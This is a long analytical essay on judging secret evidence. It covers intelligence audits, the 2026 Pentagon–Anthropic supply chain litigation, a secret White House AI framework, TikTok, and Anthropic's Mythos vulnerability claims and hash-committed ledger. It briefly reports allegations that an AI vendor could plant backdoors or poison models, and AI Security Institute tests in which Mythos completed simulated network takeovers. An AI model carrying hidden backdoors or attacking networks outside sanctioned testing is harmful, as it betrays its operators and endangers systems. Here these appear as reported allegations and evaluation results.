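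### Which secrets get opened

emptywheel (2020), a national security blog, pointed out that Page's applications had fewer Woods file violations, on average, than the 29 others. On paperwork, the notorious case was better than normal. On serious failures it was far worse, since at least two of four applications lacked sufficient grounds, compared with none of 29 in the Department's own judgment. The four all concerned one man, and agents carried errors over from one to the next, so they amount to little more than a single case. Still, anyone who had estimated the FBI's reliability from Page alone would have been badly misled.

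Secret claims that are later opened are subject to selection bias, because the way they come to light makes them unrepresentative. Lawyers sue when they suspect something is wrong, leakers copy files that disturb them, and presidents appoint commissions after disasters. Correct estimates rarely prompt such inquiries. Suppose officials make 1,000 secret claims, 100 of them unsound, and critics manage to open 30% of the unsound claims and 2% of the sound ones. Critics will then have opened 30 unsound claims and 18 sound ones, so 63% of the opened claims are unsound, compared with 10% of all the claims. Dividing the odds that an opened claim is unsound by how many times likelier unsound claims are to be opened, here 15, gives the true odds, but nobody knows that ratio for real secrets.

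Selection can also make secret claims look more reliable than they are. Governments choose most of what they declassify, and they announced the Ukraine warnings because they were confident of them. Some bad claims will never be opened because nobody suspects that they exist. Records also disappear. When the FBI checked its Woods files for more than 7,000 applications, it found at least 183 missing or incomplete. The count covered every file, so selection can't have distorted it, but it measures only whether the paperwork was there.

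The 29 applications are the closest to a random sample among tests of what secret evidence contained. Auditors picked them without waiting for a complaint and matched the mix of terrorism and espionage cases. But they did not pick them at random, and they warned that the results could not be projected onto other applications. Even in a random sample of 29, finding three applications with material errors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

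The Guantánamo rulings are the next best evidence, because the counts cover every contested case that judges decided, not just the scandalous ones. But the military had sent hundreds of prisoners home before the judges began ruling. If it released those with the weakest files first, the rulings understate how weak the original evidence was. The prisoners' early win rate could also be too high, if lawyers pressed their strongest petitions first.

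An outsider estimating the chance that a new secret claim is seriously flawed should also consider which past claims it most resembles. People mostly hear about secret evidence when somebody disputes it, as Anthropic disputed the government's account of the Amazon report, so contested claims are a closer match than all claims. On these figures, the estimate could reasonably start anywhere from 10%, the share of audited wiretap applications with a material error, to 59%, the share of early contested Guantánamo cases that the government lost. The range is wide partly because a misleading sentence in a wiretap application and a failure to justify imprisonment are different kinds of flaw. Outsiders can expect smaller inaccuracies with more confidence, since the government found them in 27 of the 29 applications when it checked its own work.

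## Government appeals to national security in AI disputes

In 2026, the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security. The Pentagon's evidence became public within months because Anthropic sued, whereas most of the secret files in the historical record took years to open. Two federal courts then read much the same material and reached opposite results.

### The Pentagon's four pages

US agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred two military uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If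 Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Invoking the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without limits.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

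Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, put the reasons in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic saw the memo only after it sued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin compared Michael's claims with the evidence.

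| Michael's claim | What came out in court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation | A deployed model is static. Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts |
| Claude could hide biases or backdoors, or "drift" as Anthropic added new data | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement |
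| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions | Michael meant a meeting at which, he said, Anthropic told officials to call for permission to cross one of its two limits |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude during an active operation | One executive made a remark to a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection |
| Anthropic had grown hostile in the press, so the Pentagon could not trust it | The Pentagon's records contained no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public |

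The shutdown claim was the most alarming and the easiest to check. In a sworn statement of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, covered only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might poison a future model, though the Pentagon controls when it installs one. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials had told it beforehand what they feared, which is the usual argument for giving an accused party a gist of the allegations.

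That left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. Outsiders can't inspect an official's distrust, just as they can't inspect a classified file, but they can ask whether the official acted as if they distrusted the company. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its restricted model, Mythos, and news reports in the court file said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

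The government could answer that a signed contract would have removed the danger. That answer works if the danger was Anthropic's limits on use, but not if it was sabotage, because government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Michael's email is much easier to explain if he wanted better terms than if he feared sabotage.

### Two statutes and two results

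On August 27 Lin called the record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of actions under one of them. Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from how the two laws define a supply chain risk.

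| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 military procurement provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
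| Whether the motive must be bad | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| What the court reviewed | The public orders of February 27 and the formal label | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, shows how much the decision depended on the definitions of two words. The majority took "manipulate" to mean to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant. On those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic openly says it does, is manipulating the model to deny its function.

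Katsas therefore didn't need the shutdown claim, because Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Media reports in the file identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

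Lin had considered similar refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. The episode is useful evidence on whether a supplier's restrictions can block government work, but it is almost useless for judging whether the supplier is a saboteur. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

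The judges also deferred to the government to different degrees. The D.C. Circuit majority invoked "more deference" for national security assessments. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how they weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Lin accepted that the government is owed deference, but found that even maximum deference could not justify a finding with no articulable basis.

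She also examined the procedure more strictly. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, and he named none in his letters. The D.C. Circuit majority, applying a similar requirement in the other law, accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every use of Claude by every contractor.

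The statutes can't explain the courts' disagreement over free speech. Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed on whether that advocacy had caused the punishment. Lin reasoned that the limits on use had caused no trouble for two years, and that the public criticism was the new factor in February. Katsas, in the passage that Reason reprinted, argued that Anthropic had also advocated AI safety for years without trouble, and that the new factor was its refusal of a contract term.

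The dates can't show whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. Katsas's strongest evidence that it wasn't the criticism is that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the same subject in January. Lin's strongest evidence that it was is Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The breadth of the punishment also supports her. An official worried about Claude in military systems has no reason to stop a defense contractor from using it for payroll, and government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order this. Lin was reviewing that order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

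The government's best argument does not depend on secret information. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. An army may reasonably want tools with no conditions attached. But that reasoning supports buying from another vendor, which Lin said the government was always free to do, and doesn't explain why the government needed a label designed for saboteurs.

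### What the judges were shown

Neither court appears to have received classified or sealed evidence. Lin noted that the government had filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. For the D.C. Circuit case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists four public volumes of evidence totaling 422 pages, and no sealed or classified filing up to August 26, a month before the ruling.

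The government argued that the 2010 law lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a supply chain risk. Judge Lin found no evidence that sensitive information had kept officials from giving Anthropic notice. The dispute is unusually informative for outsiders because they could read what the judges read and can check both courts' reasoning instead of choosing which judge to trust.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had told the lawyers at the May hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Katsas and Rao spent more of the hearing on the unpredictability of AI, and Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a real problem, but Claude's replacement would have it too.

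Henderson's written dissent addressed the meaning of the 2018 law but not the free speech question. Because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberate subversion by deception, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She pointed out that on the majority's reading such a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation rather than a risk of it. Whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

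On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing its reversal of rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts.

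### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The Pentagon kept its reasons from Anthropic, but anyone could read the laws it relied on. The rules in the White House framework for reviewing AI models before release are themselves secret, along with whatever facts officials used in writing them.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework named the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy, along with the Commerce and Treasury departments. The same day, it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply before the case ended. Allen accepts that the government should test advanced models rigorously. The complaint is that officials set up the process without legislation and described it only in general terms.

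The Vaughn index that came with the October refusal dates the seven-page framework July 31, a day before the White House says it finalized the text, which suggests that the document is the finished version. The other 29 withheld records total 53 pages. They average less than two pages each, so they are more likely to be emails or short memos than technical studies or long test procedures.

Even with the index, an outsider can't find out which abilities trigger a review under the framework, what officials may ask a company to change, what happens if the company declines, or whether the same rules apply to every company.

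The three exemptions that the White House cited for the framework differ in strength. Classification is plausible for some of it. If the framework states how much help with a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous, publishing it would show foreign governments where American officials draw the line and let a company train a model to land just below it. Officials can also fairly say that the framework is voluntary, so it isn't a law that citizens must be able to read to obey it. The exemption for information that another statute keeps secret is impossible to assess without knowing what the withheld passage says.

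The exemption for privileged communications is the weakest. It usually covers the advice and drafts that lead up to a decision, but not a policy the agency has adopted, and the White House has said the framework is final. The government might instead rely on a separate privilege for a president's communications with close advisers, which can cover final documents.

The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so an agency that withholds all 60 pages is claiming that none of them contains anything releasable. If each page independently had a 5% chance of containing a harmless passage, the chance that none did would be about 5%. The pages are not independent, since most may quote the same few sensitive lines, but a total refusal should still make an outsider suspect that officials stopped looking for passages they could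 release.

The White House could give critics what they need without releasing every page. It could publish who decides, on what legal authority, by what deadline and with what right of appeal, while withholding the tests and thresholds.

Secret rules do more damage to outside judgment than secret facts do. Once the facts come out, anyone can check whether officials applied a public rule properly, but not if the rule is still secret. Suppose officials clear one company's model and delay a rival's under a secret rule. Outsiders would see the same two outcomes whether the rival's model was more dangerous or the rival had criticized the president. This worry had some basis in September. Five days before Protect Democracy sued, Lin had found that the government had punished an AI company for its speech, although the D.C. Circuit later saw no retaliation in the Pentagon's exclusion of the company.

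Calling participation voluntary doesn't remove the problem either, because after the June order against Anthropic, a company would have to consider what might happen if it declined.

### The TikTok filings

The government didn't ask judges in either of these disputes to decide on evidence that its opponent couldn't see. It had tried to do so two years earlier, in a dispute over the video app TikTok. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. An automated recommendation system chooses what TikTok's users watch, so the dispute was partly over who should control an AI system used by some 170 million Americans. The government said China could use the app to collect their personal data and covertly manipulate what they saw.

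The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the TikTok bill 50 to 0 after a classified hearing. Its members had heard the classified information and were free to disagree in public, so their vote was better evidence than another official's assurance, though not decisive. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a classified briefing that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok. If so, the danger would be real but the remedy oddly narrow.

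TikTok and ByteDance sued in the D.C. Circuit. The government filed classified material and gave the companies versions with long passages blacked out. TikTok's lawyers asked the judges to disregard evidence the companies couldn't answer, or to have a special master examine it. In December 2024 the judges upheld the law and said they had relied on the public record. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, and said its analysis did not draw on the classified evidence.

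The public record was enough because the justices accepted a prediction and didn't require proof that China had already misused the app. TikTok collects a great deal of data and Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence work, so Congress could reasonably infer that China might one day demand the data. The government also warned of covert manipulation, but it had told the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court rested its decision on data collection.

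Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately. He was pleased that the Court had declined to consider evidence that the government had shown the judges but withheld from TikTok and its lawyers. Secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns, he wrote, because the government must normally show people the evidence against them so that they can prove it untrue. He was also glad that the Court had not endorsed the argument about covert manipulation, since what one person calls manipulation another may call editorial judgment.

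Judges who have read a secret file may find it hard to ignore, so their saying they did not rely on it is less reassuring than if they had never received it. But the courts gave reasons based on public facts, so critics can challenge those reasons without guessing what else persuaded the judges. The government's later conduct is another clue to what the files contained. President Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, took office three days after the ruling and postponed enforcement several times during 2025. He had political reasons to keep a popular app running, but postponement would have been harder to defend if the classified files had shown an immediate danger.

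### What each case was worth as evidence

Bayes' rule can give rough probabilities for these cases. The starting probabilities and rates below are invented, though starting at 50% for a contested claim is compatible with the wide range of failure rates in the historical record.

| Claim | Belief before | Event | Chance of the event if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
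| Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation | 50% | The government stopped making the claim once it was in court | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| The Pentagon had strong classified evidence against Anthropic | 20% | It gave neither court any | 30% | 100% | 7% |
| The White House framework has a sound legal basis | 50% | Officials withheld the legal basis | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| The classified TikTok files were much stronger than the public case | 30% | The courts upheld the law on the public record | 90% | 90% | 30% |

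Outsiders should have stopped giving the interference claim much weight once officials abandoned it, since those officials had every reason to defend it. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling was no reason to believe the claim again, because the majority did not rely on it. The ruling was also not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage the military. Under the majority's definition, any supplier that trains limits into its models poses a supply chain risk, whether loyal or treacherous, so the ruling was equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). The ruling did establish that Anthropic's restrictions could hinder the government, which Anthropic had never denied.

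The row on classified evidence depends on how readily the government files such material in court. It did so in the same appeals court in the TikTok case, so the table uses only a 30% chance that it would have held back strong evidence against Anthropic. Someone who thinks the Pentagon is more protective of its sources than the Justice Department was in 2024 might use 70%, and would then reach a final estimate of 15%.

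The refusal to state the framework's legal basis is more telling than the refusal to release test details, because a legal argument rarely helps an attacker and officials with a good one usually want people to know it. That refusal is a reason to doubt the framework's legality but not the quality of its tests, which could still be excellent.

The TikTok rulings give outsiders no reason to change their beliefs about what the classified files contain, because the judges would have upheld the law on the public record whatever the files showed. The public findings are evidence, and could reasonably make an outsider more worried about China's access to American data. But the rulings give no basis for inferring that the judges must have seen something terrible, since the judges said the classified files played no part in their decision.

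## What happened when AI companies withheld the evidence for their claims

AI companies also ask outsiders to take claims on trust, usually about how powerful a product is, who attacked it or what a rival has done. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but it described only a few of them. This is the most useful case of its kind because Anthropic published enough over the next seven months for outsiders to check much of the claim.

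### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes an attacker could use, in every major operating system and web browser. It also reported that Mythos could write exploits, the code that uses those mistakes. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. It gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

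In its announcement, Anthropic explained a handful of old flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. It had a good reason to withhold details of the rest, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason applies to fewer flaws as software makers fix them.

The word "thousands" rested on an extrapolation. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the rest were similar, Anthropic's remaining reports would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

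### What a hash commitment fixes

Anthropic also published 15 hash commitments, which are fingerprints of hidden documents. A hash commitment works like this:

1. The company writes a report and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string.
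3. It publishes the string and keeps the file.
4. When secrecy is no longer needed, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the same function on the file and compare the result with the string.

Outsiders can't reconstruct the report from its hash, and the company can't swap in a different report later unless it prepared two files with the same hash in advance. Making two such files would take about 2¹¹² attempts for the hashes Anthropic used in April, or around 165 million years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second.

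If the hidden file could only contain "safe" or "unsafe", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so a careful company adds random characters before hashing. This precaution matters less for a long technical report, which is much harder to guess.

A hash commitment lets outsiders check later that a company hasn't changed its report, but it is no evidence that the report is true or of how severe a flaw is. A company can hash a false or exaggerated report as easily as an accurate one. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty".

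A matching hash also doesn't show that the opened reports are typical. If a company hashes 100 reports, of which 60 are sound, and later opens 20 of the sound ones, readers see a perfect record unless they have a full list of the hashes, which would show that 80 reports are still closed. The 15 hashes Anthropic published in April covered less than 1% of the flaws it said it had found. Opening all 15 reports would have shown that Anthropic had some impressive reports at the time, but not that it had thousands.

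### Objections and early tests

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos flagged code that was fine. If a model finds every real flaw but also raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them. The 89% figure measured agreement about severity, not the rate of false alarms.

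Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that such a large claim relied on just 198 manual reviews. That many would have been enough if Anthropic had picked the reports at random, since the true rate of agreement would then probably have been between 84% and 93%. But Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws that looked most severe first, so the result might not hold for the others.

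Tom's Hardware also pointed to a commercial motive, since Anthropic sells to large companies and governments, and a frightening model attracts both. That motive is a reason to give the announcement less weight, but it is not evidence that the claim was false, because a true claim would have helped sales just as much.

Anthropic's record gave doubters some support. In February it said it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities but listed three. Malcolm (2026) noted in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that none of the three seemed to have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In April the security company VulnCheck searched CVE and found one entry explicitly credited to Glasswing.

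Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. Newport relied partly on an experiment by the security startup AISLE, in which small, cheap models recognized flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A reader replied that AISLE had given those models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Finding a mistake in one suspicious function is far easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

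The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, though the simulation had no defenders. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos had finished the takeover in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished.

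AISI, which had no product to sell, provided good evidence that Mythos could attack computer systems, but it did not test the number of flaws. The US government supplied a different kind of support. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests with Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems. Outsiders can't check which systems were affected, but the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and had little reason to exaggerate the abilities of the company's model.

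The developers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, got less impressive results from Mythos. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, which also carries *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg described a Mythos scan of some 178,000 lines of code. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, leaving one low-severity flaw. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing", although the report also described about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms.

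One project isn't enough to judge how good Mythos is, and curl is an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in its code, so few easy flaws remained. The scan is also weak evidence of how much Mythos adds on less thoroughly searched software.

Anthropic justified withholding the model more by the model's skill at writing exploits than by the number of flaws it found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). It could not determine how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and more searching finds more flaws.

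Critics had objected that Anthropic's exploit tests on Firefox ran with some of the browser's defenses off. A later academic test, ExploitBench, kept an important browser defense on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos gained full control of the targeted browser component with 21 of 41 known flaws, and that no other model did so with any of them in the same setup. Anthropic ran the trials of its models, but the academics who built the test checked the transcripts.

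### The ledger to November 2

On May 22 Anthropic opened a public ledger with a hash for each finding it had reported or planned to report. A finding's project and type stay hidden until its disclosure window closes. Then anyone can download the original file and check it against the hash, following the steps in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the reports it hasn't opened. This was a big improvement on the earlier 15 hashes, which Anthropic had chosen itself.

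The figures below cover every flaw that Claude models reported in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. "Candidates" are possible flaws the models flagged before any human check.

| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Share of reviewed findings confirmed | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
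| Share of candidates reviewed | 8% | 19% | 17% |

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). The fixes are the strongest evidence in the ledger, because maintainers are busy, often unpaid, and have no reason to flatter Anthropic. The 12% fix rate isn't a sign that the other findings were false, because maintainers had more reports than they could handle and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

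The ledger shows that Claude models found thousands of real flaws. Even if the outside firms had wrongly confirmed a third of the 6,009 findings, about 4,000 would remain. An outsider who followed Newport's rule and almost entirely discounted the claim would have been badly wrong on this point.

How many were serious is less clear. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62% of the total, as high or critical. The November ledger looks much better, with exact agreement on severity in 88% of 1,868 findings. But Anthropic reports the most serious confirmed flaws first, so findings that reviewers downgraded were probably less likely to reach the ledger.

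Agreement was lowest for critical findings. Claude rated 302 of those 1,868 findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170, or 56%. The firms rated 1,411 findings high or critical in total, including 189 critical. The April projection of over a thousand more critical flaws was therefore far from confirmed, although most candidates still had no outside review.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by August. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model can't see.

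The 94.2% rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that were reviewed. The rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, to 99%, if all of them were. Anthropic gave priority to the findings that looked most serious, which might be easier to confirm than the rest, or more likely to be exaggerated. A random sample of 400 candidates would have shown the overall rate to within about five percentage points.

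Anthropic also hired the six firms that did the reviews. The firms had some reason to please their client, but also to protect their reputations, since maintainers would see the reports they approved. Their definition of a real flaw includes even flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so a reviewer might have counted some of the reports that curl's developers dismissed. The firms never saw 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings, because Anthropic sent those straight to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

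Better results on new findings can't fully explain the rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368 but the number of confirmed findings grew by 1,433, so Anthropic or the firms must have reclassified or recounted some old ones. Anthropic says that it stopped counting duplicates of its own findings in its November totals of reported flaws, and a similar change may have raised the confirmation rate.

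Other totals don't match either. The November dashboard counts 629 fixed flaws, while the ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also marks 419 entries as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. Garrity thought a high number of withdrawals cast doubt on the confirmation rate, but withdrawals are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a report, which gives the report a new hash. The duplicates matter more because they had inflated the earlier totals.

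In May, Anthropic said that the hashes in the ledger would let it prove when it had committed to a finding. But according to the November page, the commitment date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. If an entry is dated April but first appeared in August, outsiders can be sure only that the report existed by August. The date matters when somebody else finds the same flaw, and Garrity counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

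A hash does not force a company to reveal the file on time. In June, Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed, and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. But Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find them.

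This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to keep Mythos from the public in April, which depends on how much attackers would have gained from it beyond the models they already had, and on how much the delay helped defenders. The exploit tests are better evidence on the first question than any count of flaws. The ledger offers a little evidence on the second, since it shows that people took months to fix even a small share of what the models found.

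### GPT-2 and a danger that did not appear

OpenAI had withheld a model on safety grounds seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released only a much smaller version, saying that people could use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI published samples of the full model's writing and disclosed how many attempts some of them had taken. The best-known sample, a story about unicorns, took ten. Knowing that it was a good result out of ten made this filtered evidence easier for readers to judge.

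OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2 and trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The GPT-2 episode confirmed that the model existed and could write as well as the samples suggested, but it gave little support to the alarm. The lack of strong evidence of misuse does not prove that nobody misused the model, since machine-written spam is hard to trace. OpenAI had also presented the staged release as an experiment in caution. Still, critics of Mythos had some reason to cite GPT-2, because it showed that a company could sincerely or conveniently overestimate a danger that only it could examine. The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence, because GPT-2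 had no comparable list of flaws that other people could confirm.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left.

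In March 2024, OpenAI's new board published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, but not the full report. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had fired Altman because it lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. The summary deserves some weight, but OpenAI commissioned the review just after reinstating Altman and decided what to publish.

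More specific accusations came out later. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made public in late 2025, the company's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged he had relied partly on secondhand accounts.

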